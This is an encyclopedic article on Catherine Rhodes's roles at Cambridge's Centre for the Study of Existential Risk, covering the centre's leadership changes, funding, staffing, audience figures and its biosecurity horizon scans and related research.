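# Catherine Rhodes's leadership of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

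## The centre and Catherine Rhodes's two jobs there

Catherine Rhodes specialises in the international governance of biotechnology and biological weapons. She worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, as an academic project manager from about 2016 and then as executive director from April 2019 until 2021. CSER studies dangers that could end human life or bring down civilisation, including nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence.

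### The centre

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, Rees was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn was a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. The University of Cambridge announced the plan for the centre that November. It said Price became interested in the subject after a chance meeting with Tallinn, who told him that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price then introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had already written on catastrophic risk. In arguing for a centre at Cambridge, Price conceded that the ideas sounded like science fiction, and worried that if this kept serious researchers away, any real danger would go unstudied.

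In 2012 the centre was still a proposal. Tallinn gave the money to set it up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on emerging technologies who came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was its first executive director. His *Curriculum Vitae* gives October 2014 as his start date. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. The slow start probably explains why CSER (2022), in a job advertisement, gave 2015 as the year it was established.

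CSER belongs to the university and hires through its recruitment system. It also shares some administration with its sister centre for AI research, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In 2021 the two centres were looking for one administrator to lead their department's support staff, according to the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on existential risk.

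CSER reports to a Management Board every four to six months and publishes a version of each report, such as the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*. These public versions are the fullest record of Rhodes's time as director, but the centre's staff wrote them for the people overseeing their work.

In those reports CSER gives itself three goals: understanding, impact and field-building. Understanding means research on existential risk. Impact means working with others, including governments and companies, on ways to reduce it. Field-building means drawing academics, technologists and policymakers into a worldwide community that works on the problem. A workshop that led to no publication might still serve the third goal, so anyone running CSER could not judge it by its papers alone.

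### What counts as an existential risk

In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Sergay asked how CSER defines existential risk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described a threat that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". This definition includes disasters that some people survive, such as a nuclear war that damaged the planet so badly that the survivors could not rebuild. Gilgallon's wording for the Future of Life Institute is almost identical, so the definition was not unique to CSER.

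CSER did not always keep to Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition of existential risk. The abstract of a paper Rhodes co-wrote, reprinted in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* of early 2020, defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction "or the collapse of human civilization", without requiring the collapse to be permanent. That wording would include a collapse followed by recovery some centuries later, which Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition would not, or at least not obviously.

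A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of disaster on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. The category is wider than existential risk. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the damage could never be repaired. *Extreme technological risk* is CSER's own term for catastrophic or existential risk from powerful technologies.

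Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that one reason for concentrating on technology and human activity is that natural threats of this size are rare, while human power over the planet is growing. An asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs some 65 million years ago, and the last supervolcano that came close to ending the human species erupted about 70,000 years ago. He placed the turning point in human power at the first nuclear test. He added that many of the technologies are *dual use*, meaning they can serve good or harmful ends. Biotechnology may cure diseases, but it may also give someone a modified influenza virus or a better biological weapon.

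### Academic project manager, about 2016 to 2019

Rhodes worked on dual use in biology before she came to Cambridge. Her background is in international relations. She received funding for her doctorate through a project at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. From 2008 to 2015 she worked at Manchester University's Institute for Science, Ethics and Innovation. According to her CSER biography, her research there covered how international organisations take scientific advice, what responsibilities scientists have globally, and how states govern genetic resources.

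The publications that CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, lists for her are mostly about rules and whether institutions apply them. A 2009 article attributes the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain to a failure to apply international biosafety and biosecurity standards. A 2014 policy paper is about what the Biological Weapons Convention could learn from how other bodies review science and technology. This work is useful preparation for a centre that wants to influence governments. Its value as preparation for managing a centre is harder to assess, because neither biography mentions her running a department or centre before Cambridge.

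An academic project manager does research and also keeps other people's research going. At a centre that depends on grants, the management work matters more than the title suggests. Researchers are hired on fixed terms, often with money from a single funder. In 2019, for instance, CSER recruited for a 12-month post and a 36-month post, each funded by a different foundation. Someone has to coordinate the separate projects and have new ones ready before the existing funding runs out.

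In an undated advertisement from about the end of its first year of research, CSER sought an academic project manager to work with the executive director and the research team to coordinate and develop the centre's projects and find new directions for research. The manager would also build collaborations with other academic centres, industry and policymakers, and act as an "ambassador" for the research outside Cambridge. CSER wanted a doctorate in a relevant subject or equivalent experience. It is unclear whether Rhodes filled this vacancy, because her colleague Haydn Belfield later held the same title.

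Most of the record from these years concerns Rhodes's work as an ambassador. In her talk *Bringing Existential Risk Home*, given at TEDxUCLWomen in November 2017, Rhodes (2017) discussed how communities of any size can act on a risk that crosses the boundaries between them. The organisers introduced her as a "researcher and project manager". She also spoke at a public workshop on 7 and 8 September, part of a guest researcher programme on existential risk at GoCAS, a centre for advanced studies in Gothenburg. CSER's notice gives no year, but it lists her as academic project manager, which puts the workshop in 2018 or earlier. Sergay also interviewed her, along with Price, Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was still executive director. Her coordination work inside the centre is less well documented, and there is little evidence of how well she did it, except that CSER then gave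 her the top job.

### The reorganisation of April 2019

Until 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh handled most of CSER's leadership alone. According to a CRASSH biography from that period, he led the centre's research direction, strategy and management, secured its funding and recruited its staff. He was also principal investigator on its research projects, which made him responsible to funders for how their grants were spent.

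In April 2019 CSER divided this up. It told its Management Board that Rhodes had become executive director, with "primary responsibility for leadership and management of the Centre's research and operations". Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director. Simon Beard, a researcher at the centre who also publishes as SJ Beard, became academic programme manager. Belfield stayed on as academic project manager and Clare Arnstein as research project administrator.

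In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes attributed the change to the growth of the research portfolio, which a new five-year grant had just made possible. Each also took charge of a joint programme in their own field, so the split followed expertise as well as rank. Rhodes led the collaboration with BioRISC, a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led AI: Futures and Responsibility, with the Leverhulme Centre.

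At least part of the plan predated April. CSER's *Hiring Senior Research Associate* (2018) advertised the post of academic programme manager in September 2018, with funding for three years. The job was more senior than the one Rhodes was then doing. Its duties included managing the postdoctoral researchers, handling research budgets and looking for new funding, none of which appears in the project manager's advertisement. Beard's version of the job covered work across all the research projects and help with communications, fundraising, policy engagement, conferences and visitors, according to *Dr SJ Beard*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy, the Cambridge body that connects researchers with government.

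It is harder to establish who made which decisions than who held which title. "Primary responsibility" implies that somebody else had a share, and CSER never specified the co-director's share. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes signed the funding announcement together, on behalf of the whole team. Grant holders did some of the hiring. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, for example, recruited a researcher for their own project on AI. Senior staff and visitors ran their own workshops. Beard led one on evaluating extreme technological risks in June 2019, and Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting scholar, led another on biosecurity governance in July, although biosecurity was Rhodes's own field. For most other appointments, CSER wrote only that "we" had hired someone. It is also unclear whether Rhodes took over as principal investigator on any of the grants Ó hÉigeartaigh had held.

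Rhodes's post as executive director was more than ceremonial, but holding it is not enough to credit her with every paper and appointment of these years. The management team of 2019 had five members and no deputy director. Two years later CSER's *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (2021) advertised a new post that would relieve the executive director of day-to-day operations: delivering the research programmes, managing people and money, and maintaining partnerships. By then CSER had about 30 staff, and it wanted someone with experience of budgets in the millions. Before that post existed, the same work must have fallen to Rhodes and the small group around her, though nobody recorded how they divided it.

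Rhodes remained a working academic and evidently kept the ambassador's duties of her old job when she took the new one. CSER listed eight academic engagements for her in the six months from April 2019. She chaired a working group on foresight at a NATO-sponsored workshop in Lausanne on security and synthetic biology, led a roundtable on interdisciplinary research for Schmidt Science Fellows, and gave a paper in Manchester on "Mundane Crises and Failures of Governance".

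### Dating the directorship

Rhodes became executive director in 2019, a year earlier than the April 2020 date given in some secondary accounts. CSER described the change to its Management Board in its report for April to September 2019, which also includes evidence Rhodes had submitted to a parliamentary inquiry as executive director. CSER's biography of her gives the years as 2019 to 2021. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Catherine Rhodes* gives the same dates in the same words, so it is not independent confirmation.

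The wrong year may come from the delay in announcing the appointment publicly. In a report it wrote in February 2020, CSER listed the funding announcement, which included a paragraph on the new directors, among its activities since September 2019. A reader who knew only the announcement could easily date the appointment several months late. But the appointment cannot have been made in April 2020, because the announcement was out by February.

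The end of the directorship is less well documented. CSER and the Centre for Science and Policy both date it to 2021 without giving a month. On 27 May, CSER (2021) advertised for a deputy director, with applications due by 4 July and interviews planned for the last week of July. The advertisement mentions "the Executive Director" but gives no name, so it doesn't establish whether Rhodes was still in post. Jessica Bland, who had worked on foresight for governments and charities, got the job and joined during 2021, according to CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022).

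Ó hÉigeartaigh took over from Rhodes, returning to the post he had held until 2019. The evidence is a later staff list, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, which has Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director, Bland as deputy director and Rhodes as a research affiliate. CSER's published summaries of its reports for May to December 2021 do not mention the handover. In the first, CSER (2022) noted that Ó hÉigeartaigh had met the Cabinet minister Penny Mordaunt to discuss national resilience, but he might have done so as either co-director or executive director. No public source gives a reason for Rhodes's departure.

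In the same year CSER advertised for another academic programme manager to work alongside the executive director, the deputy and other line managers (*Senior Research Associate*, 2021). Applications closed in October, and by the end of the year CSER had appointed Paul Ingram as its second academic programme manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh's return did not last long either. In October 2022 CSER closed applications for a new post of director, which "develops and succeeds" that of executive director. The director would be responsible for research reputation, fundraising, operations and the centre's long-term future within the university.

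## How the centre was funded and how it grew

CSER pays its researchers mostly with grants and gifts that last a few years and are often given for a stated purpose. A foundation funds a project, other donors match its contribution, and the centre uses the money to create fixed-term jobs. Rhodes inherited part of her funding, since the five-year grant that CSER announced during her directorship dates from a year before she became director.

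### The European bid and the first Templeton grant

CSER first tried to fund its research with a single large grant from the European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union. It applied for a five-year programme entitled "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for all of CSER's first research programme, according to its *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, who later chaired the Management Board, joined the bid as a co-investigator. The bid got through two rounds but failed in the last.

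The reviewers had ranked the proposal highly, so its quality was probably not the main obstacle. Research councils mostly fund established disciplines, and existential risk was not one. In a 2019 journal editorial, Rhodes and her co-editor Olle Häggström still did not consider it established. The centre quoted the editorial in its report for November 2018 to April 2019.

Private donors kept the centre going. Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, added to Tallinn's original gift. The centre's *CSER funding update* lists what their money would cover for a year: workshops and lectures, building a research network, media work, and "grantwriting and fundraising".

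The larger grant came in 2015, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave $2,744,668, or about $915,000 a year, for "Managing Extreme Technological Risk". Price directed the project, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018, according to Sergay. Its brief was loose enough to support building a centre. Price's team would start with a rough model of what studying and managing these risks requires, test parts of it, and revise it.

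Staff joined quickly once the centre had the money. Shahar Avin started in September 2015, Rhodes in January 2016, Beard in April and Adrian Currie in June. These dates come from *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the 2021 national assessment of research. Currie left for a lectureship at Exeter at the end of August 2018, a month before the grant's listed end. But CSER was still recruiting for the project that year, so the foundation had probably allowed it more time to spend the money.

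### The settlement of 2019

In the announcement that explained the change of directors, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes also reported a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, matching funds from philanthropists and foundations, and some new and renewed grants. This money would fund the research programmes from 2019 to 2024. They described this as CSER's shift from a "start-up" research group to an established one, both in Cambridge and in global debates.

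The Isaac Newton Trust is a charity that distributes money from Trinity College across the university. Its trustees awarded CSER £668,145 over five years towards salaries, according to the trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). The trust's *Annual Report* for that year describes the award as "partial support of three research associates", which works out at roughly £45,000 per post per year. CSER had applied under a new scheme for projects of strategic value to the university, with a ceiling of £1 million. The scheme received nine applications, seven of which reached the second round. The trust's director almost certainly meant CSER when she wrote of "funding to secure the future of a major research Centre".

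Price was the named grant holder, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was still executive director when the trustees made the award. According to the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh had also helped develop the proposal that won the Leverhulme Trust's grant for the sister centre on AI. Belfield and Avin met potential donors in San Francisco in June 2018, and that autumn the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told its board of "continued success in fundraising for CSER's next stage". Rhodes may have helped with any of this, but no source describes her part. From April 2019, she was more clearly responsible for the centre that the money paid for.

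The trust usually requires a recipient to find matching funds, typically from outside the university, so CSER could tell a donor that a gift would help to secure a larger package. Apart from the trust, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked nine funders by name: the individual donor Luke Ding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ahren Innovation Capital, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute Fund, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation.

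The two directors also thanked "other generous benefactors". They did not state any amounts or say which gifts matched the trust's money, so the size of the whole settlement is unknown.

According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the second Templeton grant, for the project of the same name, was worth $1,606,435 and ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under Rees's direction. At about $535,000 a year, it was well below the first Templeton grant but still far more per year than the Isaac Newton Trust was giving. The trust's contribution mattered more for its length and the matching gifts than for its size.

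The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave much less money, but with fewer restrictions. For its grants in the last quarter of 2019, the fund and Tallinn asked six people to estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and used the estimates to set the amounts. CSER received $50,000 from the fund and $20,000 from Tallinn, both for general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The process favours organisations that at least one of the six is excited about, so a grant does not show that all of them rated CSER highly. Tallinn also gave $80,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group in Parliament that Cambridge students had set up with CSER's help. That money went through another charity and was not available for CSER to spend. By June 2022 CSER had received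 a total of more than $200,000 from the fund, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

CSER was now more "established", in that it could offer some jobs lasting several years, which it could not have done on Wage's and Elenowitz's money. But the Isaac Newton Trust's policy was to help new projects get started and to commit to none for more than five years. The Trust was also drawing on its reserves to pay for these large grants. Its reserves fell from £6.9 million to £3.5 million in the year to June 2019, and its *Annual Report* for that year warned that its approach to grant-giving would have to change. CSER therefore had no good reason to expect similar funding from the Trust in 2024.

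### From grants to posts

By September 2019 CSER had hired three research associates. The Isaac Newton Trust paid for one post, on global justice, which ran to 2023. The Grantham Foundation paid for another, a 36-month post on population and sustainability. Templeton paid for most of the third, a 12-month post on responsible innovation. CSER had also hired two part-time assistants for Ellen Quigley's research on responsible investment, and had funds for them until June 2020.

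"A Science of Global Risk" added three more people. Lara Mani, who worked on communication, and Catherine Richards, a part-time assistant to Rees, started in January 2020. Clarissa Rios Rojas, who worked on public policy, started in March. Mani's and Rios Rojas's posts correspond closely to parts of the proposal, which had promised a wider community of users and policy solutions.

This arrangement limited what Rhodes could plan. An environmental foundation was paying for a researcher on population and sustainability, and the centre could hardly move that person to AI just because AI had become more urgent. The end dates were also a problem, because under the terms CSER published, one set of posts would finish in June 2020, another around the end of that year, and others in 2022 and 2023. Someone on a 12-month contract has to start looking for another job about halfway through it.

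In early 2020 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advertised for up to three research associates and a senior research associate "from any relevant field", who could join existing work or start something new. This gave Rhodes and her colleagues more freedom, because they could choose the people first and the subjects afterwards. The grant for the posts ran to August 2024. CSER did not name it in its report for October 2019 to January 2020, but the dates fit the five-year settlement. If the settlement did fund the posts, this was where it helped most. Administrative help was slower to arrive, and in the same report CSER planned to recruit more "as soon as we are able".

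### Counting the staff

CSER's reports make its growth look faster than it was, because the same job can appear as a vacancy, then an appointment, then a new colleague. CSER reported five hires by September 2019 and four more by early 2020, then welcomed six researchers between May and September 2020. These add up to 15, but John Burden is in both of the last two groups because he accepted his post months before he started. Jess Whittlestone, one of the six, had already appeared as a new researcher in spring 2019, when she was working jointly for CSER and the sister centre.

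Counting people by start date gives a lower number. Natalie Jones began in October 2019, according to the university, and Mani, Richards and Rios Rojas began in early 2020. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) then welcomed Burden, Freya Jephcott, Tom Hobson, Matthijs Maas and Alex McLaughlin, as well as Whittlestone. That makes nine newcomers in a year, not counting Whittlestone, though the true figure may be a few higher because CSER did not name the people it had hired by September 2019.

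Nine arrivals is a lot for a centre of this size, but the net increase in staff is unclear because CSER did not report departures consistently. An undated page on CSER's website lists a full-time team of fourteen, and the centre had about 30 staff by mid-2021. It probably grew a good deal between the two counts, but the higher figure may include part-timers.

### Visitors and interns

CSER could grow by hosting visitors, not all of whom needed a salary from the centre. Many had jobs or fellowships elsewhere, and Tufts University paid for a student who spent two months helping Sam Weiss Evans. In Rhodes's first year the visitors included Rumtin Sepasspour, an adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, who stayed four months, and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, who stayed five days. According to the university's case study, CSER has had more than 60 visitors since its foundation,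 presumably counting a five-day visit the same as a year-long one.

The first internship scheme, in summer 2019, is easier to judge because CSER followed up on it. Four interns worked under Avin, Beard and Luke Kemp. Ross Gruetzemacher co-wrote two conference papers. Amritha Jayanti wrote a report on autonomous weapons with Avin and then took a job at Harvard's Belfer Center. Nathaniel Cooke worked on Kemp's database of civilisations, and Siebe Rozendal wrote a report on uncertainties in the study of catastrophic risk. These are good results for one summer, though Avin, Beard and Kemp did the supervising and the centre chose the examples.

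Covid-19 stopped much of this. CSER postponed several visits planned for 2020 and explored running the internships remotely. It also moved its international conference from April to November and put it online.

### The audience figures

CSER gave its board the size of its audience in each report:

| Report up to | Newsletter subscribers | Twitter followers | Facebook followers | Website visitors |
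|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 6,394 | 5,184 | 2,049 | 53,726 since August 2017 |
| April 2019 | 6,602 | 6,343 | 2,208 | 14,000 in 90 days |
| September 2019 | 6,942 | 7,842 | 2,537 | 11,243 in two months |
| January 2020 | over 7,000 | 8,542 | 2,701 | 12,202 in two months |
| September 2020 | 7,615 | 10,450 | 3,001 | 9,347 in two months |

In the year to September 2020, CSER's newsletter audience grew by about 10% and its Twitter audience by 33%, while visits to its website fell by 17%. CSER introduced the last set of figures with the line "We're reaching more and more people with our research", although only three of the four measures had risen.

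Follower counts nearly always rise, because few people unsubscribe. Website visits are a better guide to current interest, but they vary with the news. The figure for April 2019 comes to about 9,300 over 60 days, almost the same as in September 2020, so the fall may only be a return to normal after a busy winter. Any effect of Rhodes's directorship is hard to see in these figures. The Twitter account had been growing faster before she became director, from 778 followers in December 2016.

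These figures don't show who was reading, since a minister's adviser and a student each count as one subscriber. The figures also leave out most of the people who came across CSER's ideas elsewhere. Two BBC articles by its researchers drew over 1.5 million views in early 2019, far more than the centre's website could.

### After 2021

The centre's later growth came under Rhodes's successors. According to its *University of Cambridge* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, whose fund was among the donors of 2019, recommended a $1 million grant to CSER. Its support paid for a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. According to the grant summary, CSER could not have recruited a director without the money. This is plausible, since project grants seldom pay for a director, but a grateful recipient would be expected to make that claim.

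In 2023 CSER became part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the first students started its master's course in October 2025. Teaching may give the centre a firmer place in the university than research grants could. A staff list from the Centre for Science and Policy already includes Charlotte Hammer, an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, among the research associates.

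In 2026 CSER is still one of the Institute for Technology and Humanity's three research centres. Connelly's post lasts until the middle of 2028 if it runs its full length. The centre's present income is harder to establish, but it still seeks donations. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, invites the public to give by card or direct debit.

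## The research programme on biological, environmental and AI risks

When Sergay asked Rhodes to rank the dangers that CSER studied, she put climate change and overpopulation above some of the technological ones, including those in her own field. She thought the first two got less attention because they were already under way. The interview is undated, but Price mentions London's recent action against Uber, which suggests it took place in autumn 2017.

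Rhodes did not think any biological threat could end humanity by itself. A disease might do so if combined with another disaster, or if societies could not adapt to it quickly enough. She was also worried about computer security, because so much biological information is now digital and passes through companies that read and make DNA.

Rhodes ranked state weapons programmes first among biological threats, because terrorists could not yet match what a state could build. She thought a terrorist attack with a biological agent fairly likely, but expected it to be small and to do more harm through fear than through deaths. She considered influenza the main natural threat, and expected a pandemic within a few years, on a scale of millions to hundreds of millions of people. The Covid-19 pandemic began about two years later, caused by a coronavirus rather than influenza.

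She ranked biological technology, taken alone, below general AI, which could handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. But she called general AI "a further risk", probably meaning one further off. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that hardly any experts then expected it in less than 20 years. Price, by contrast, worried most about AI, because he thought it would turn out either very well or very badly, with little in between.

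CSER worked on all of these dangers at once, so it did not have to settle this disagreement. It had four strands of research: global catastrophic biological risks, extreme risks and the global environment, risks from AI, and managing extreme technological risks. The first three are divided by the source of the danger, which fits awkwardly with Rhodes's view that combinations matter most. The fourth can include questions that apply to every source, such as how to estimate a risk.

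### How a horizon scan works

Rhodes did most of her research at CSER in the biological strand, and much of it used horizon scans, in which a group of experts follows a structured process to identify emerging issues before they become widely known. Price told Sergay that CSER had worked with people who used the technique on environmental risks. One of them was William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) applied his procedure to the engineering of living things. Rhodes was the paper's third author.

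Each of the 27 participants, all from Britain or the United States, submitted between two and five issues. The organisers sent round an example to show how broad an issue should be. "Dual-use research" was too broad and a single symposium on it too narrow, but a change in how a government regulates one kind of dual-use experiment was about right. The organisers then merged duplicates, which left 70 issues. Every participant privately gave each issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and likely impact, and noted whether they had already heard of it.

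Raw scores are hard to compare, because some people mark generously and some use more of the scale than others. The organisers therefore converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − the participant's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that participant's scores

For a participant whose scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, a score of 700 becomes a z-score of +1. A score of 550 also becomes +1 for a participant with the same average but a standard deviation of 50. The organisers ranked the issues by their average z-score and reduced the list to 34, after giving participants a chance to rescue any issue about to be cut.

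Two or three people, generally not specialists in the issue, then looked into each one that remained. In November 2016 the group met in Cambridge, discussed the issues in turn and scored them again in private. The 20 highest-scoring issues made the list, with two late changes. The group merged one issue into another, and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces because they fell outside the subject. Wintle and colleagues published the 20 in three groups, according to how soon each might matter.

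Luke Kemp led the second scan, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), which kept most of the procedure but recruited more widely, with 38 participants from six continents. Rhodes was on the panel that chose them. The participants cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. At the workshop, anyone who had proposed an issue could not discuss it until at least three others had. The organisers also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

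Of the final 20 issues, 11 had been outside the top 20 in the first round of scoring. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that the workshop discussion had changed people's minds, and it probably had. But only 25 of the 38 participants attended, so some of the movement may reflect who was missing. The movement also doesn't show that the final list was better.

### What the scans picked out

The issues on the 2020 list included the growth of laboratories that run experiments to order for customers elsewhere. These laboratories make research cheaper and open it to more people, but they may not know why a customer wants an experiment done. The list also included philanthropy. Private donors, who provided most of CSER's own funding, can pay for unusual research over long periods, with less public accountability than government funders.

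A third was the use of gene drives in farming. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Rhodes had raised gene drives with Sergay as her main example of a possible accident. She said that existing rules assumed a modified organism would not spread by itself, and that regulators had not caught up with the urgency of the problem.

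The 2017 group had put human genome editing among the issues most relevant within five years, and He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes before the second scan appeared. The group was less accurate about the timing of "platform" technologies, which let developers adapt an existing vaccine design to a new disease. It expected these to matter most in more than ten years, but by May 2020 developers were already testing Covid-19 vaccines built on them. Two cases are too few to judge the method by, and Kemp and colleagues suggested that future scans should come with systematic checks of their accuracy.

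The issues the scans identified were also less novel than one might expect. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of a given issue on the final 2020 list. Many of the issues also have little to do with human extinction. Growing replacement organs in pigs, for example, raises questions about ethics and cost, but it is hard to see how it could bring down civilisation, even in combination with something else. Kemp and colleagues suggested that a future scan could be restricted to catastrophic risks. The two scans CSER had run were more useful for biotechnology policy in general than for the study of existential risk.

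### The 80 questions

The other large exercise aimed to identify gaps in knowledge. The British government had published a biological security strategy in 2018 without specifying what research it needed. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) set out to list those research needs in *80 questions for UK biological security*. Rhodes was one of six people on the panel that chose the participants and ran the sessions. The invitations went out in April 2019, the month she became executive director.

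The panel invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part, including officials from five government agencies. Participants had to propose questions that research could answer with facts and whose answers didn't depend on anyone's values. After consulting another 168 people, they had 450 questions. In June, 32 of the participants voted for the best tenth of the questions in each category they knew well.

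At a workshop in July, small groups reworded the questions and graded them gold, silver or bronze, awarding 80 golds. In the final session, the whole group demoted 11 of these and promoted 11 others. The participants decided mostly by open consensus, which protected them less from group pressure than the private scoring used in a horizon scan.

Some of the questions soon became urgent, such as how to carry out a quarantine and get people to comply with it, and whether social media could help to detect an outbreak early. Still, the participants were evidently thinking of influenza, as Rhodes had been in 2017. Four of the 18 questions on disease concern it and none mentions coronaviruses, although one covers diseases not yet identified. Six of the 13 questions on misuse are about overseeing research and new technologies. State weapons programmes, which Rhodes had ranked first, come up less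 directly, in questions on verification, what might drive the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention.

Kemp pointed out in *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021) that an international index had ranked Britain second for health security in the year before the pandemic. That is a fair argument for asking harder questions, but it is less certain that the 80 questions chosen were the right ones. Kemp and colleagues admitted that they had no specialists in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, but were confident that a similarly varied group would produce similar results. The two bioengineering scans give some reason to doubt this, because half the participants in the second were new and the list changed substantially. However, the second group also used a broader definition of the subject and had three more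 years of research to draw on.

### BioRISC and the coronavirus list

CSER worked with BioRISC on both the 80 questions and the second scan. St Catharine's College launched BioRISC in the Houses of Parliament in 2019, and Rhodes was a senior research associate there as well as CSER's director. BioRISC's researchers define biosecurity broadly, studying everything from weapons to invasive mussels. For one project they extracted data from more than 200 publications to find the best ways to control ten invasive plants. BioRISC also helped to run and pay for Weiss Evans's workshop on biosecurity governance, which led to an article in *Science* in 2020.

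By July 2021 BioRISC had produced over 30 peer-reviewed publications, according to St Catharine's College (2021). Adding this number to CSER's output would double-count some work, because both organisations count the second scan and the 80 questions as theirs.

The partnership's best-known project began in March 2020, when Sutherland led a "solution scan" for ways to slow the spread of the coronavirus without relying on drugs or vaccines. In a solution scan, researchers collect as many possible answers to a problem as they can before judging any of them. The team started from their own experience, searched the literature and asked for ideas on social media. They had 275 options by 16 April, when St Catharine's College published *Study identifies 275 ways to reduce spread of coronavirus following lockdown* (2020). Policymakers and members of the public then sent in more.

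*A solution scan of societal options to reduce transmission and spread* (Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists 519 options. Rhodes was one of its six authors from CSER. A museum that wanted to reopen, for example, could find timed tickets, one-way routes and separate entrances and exits on the list, but it would have to work out for itself which of these were affordable and likely to succeed.

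Sutherland and colleagues had not assessed whether any of the options worked, and they warned that some might backfire. Closing pubs early, for example, might reduce infections, or it might send everyone into the street at once. The argument for listing the options anyway is that people often don't know what they are. In an earlier study, 92 conservation practitioners knew of only 57% of the possible measures against a problem they were responsible for.

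The Independent mistook the scan's list of options for advice in an article titled *Cambridge University suggests one-way public spaces and using tongs while shopping*. St Catharine's College, describing its own project, said that more than 70 media outlets covered the scan and that the Irish government used it in planning for the end of lockdown. The college did not specify which options Ireland adopted.

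### A bibliography for every strand

In all four strands, relevant research appears in many disciplines and nobody can read all of it. In 2019 Gorm Shackelford, who worked with BioRISC, led a paper on a partial remedy called The Existential Risk Research Assessment, or TERRA. Rhodes was the third of the paper's 19 authors.

TERRA is a bibliography that gains new publications every month. Volunteers read titles and abstracts to decide which publications are relevant, and machine learning does part of the sorting. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months. Shackelford and his co-authors wanted methods like this to support systematic reviews, which try to find and assess all the research on a question, but they acknowledged several obstacles.

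### The environment and AI

Rhodes's colleagues led the other strands. In the environmental strand, Ellen Quigley studied whether the University of Cambridge, which had assets of about £3.5 billion, should sell its investments in fossil fuels. People at the university agreed on the need to cut emissions but not on whether selling would help. Quigley's report drew on interviews, focus groups and published research. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, it set out the case on each side, with costed scenarios.

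Asaf Tzachor worked on food, which connected the programme's environmental and AI research. He surveyed 72 scientists and researchers about the supply chains for staple crops, and interviewed specialists at bodies such as the World Bank. The respondents expected nearly every stage of these chains to become more vulnerable over the next ten years. AI could help, but it would probably be hardest to introduce in the developing countries that needed it most.

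Sabin Roman more directly addressed Rhodes's question of whether societies can withstand a shock. He and Erika Palmer used equations to model how the size of the Western Roman Empire's army, its territory and its coinage affected one another over a thousand years. In the model, the best way to prevent decline was to stop debasing the coinage and to shrink the army and the territory under Marcus Aurelius. The model covers only one empire and three variables, so it offers little guidance for a modern society facing a pandemic.

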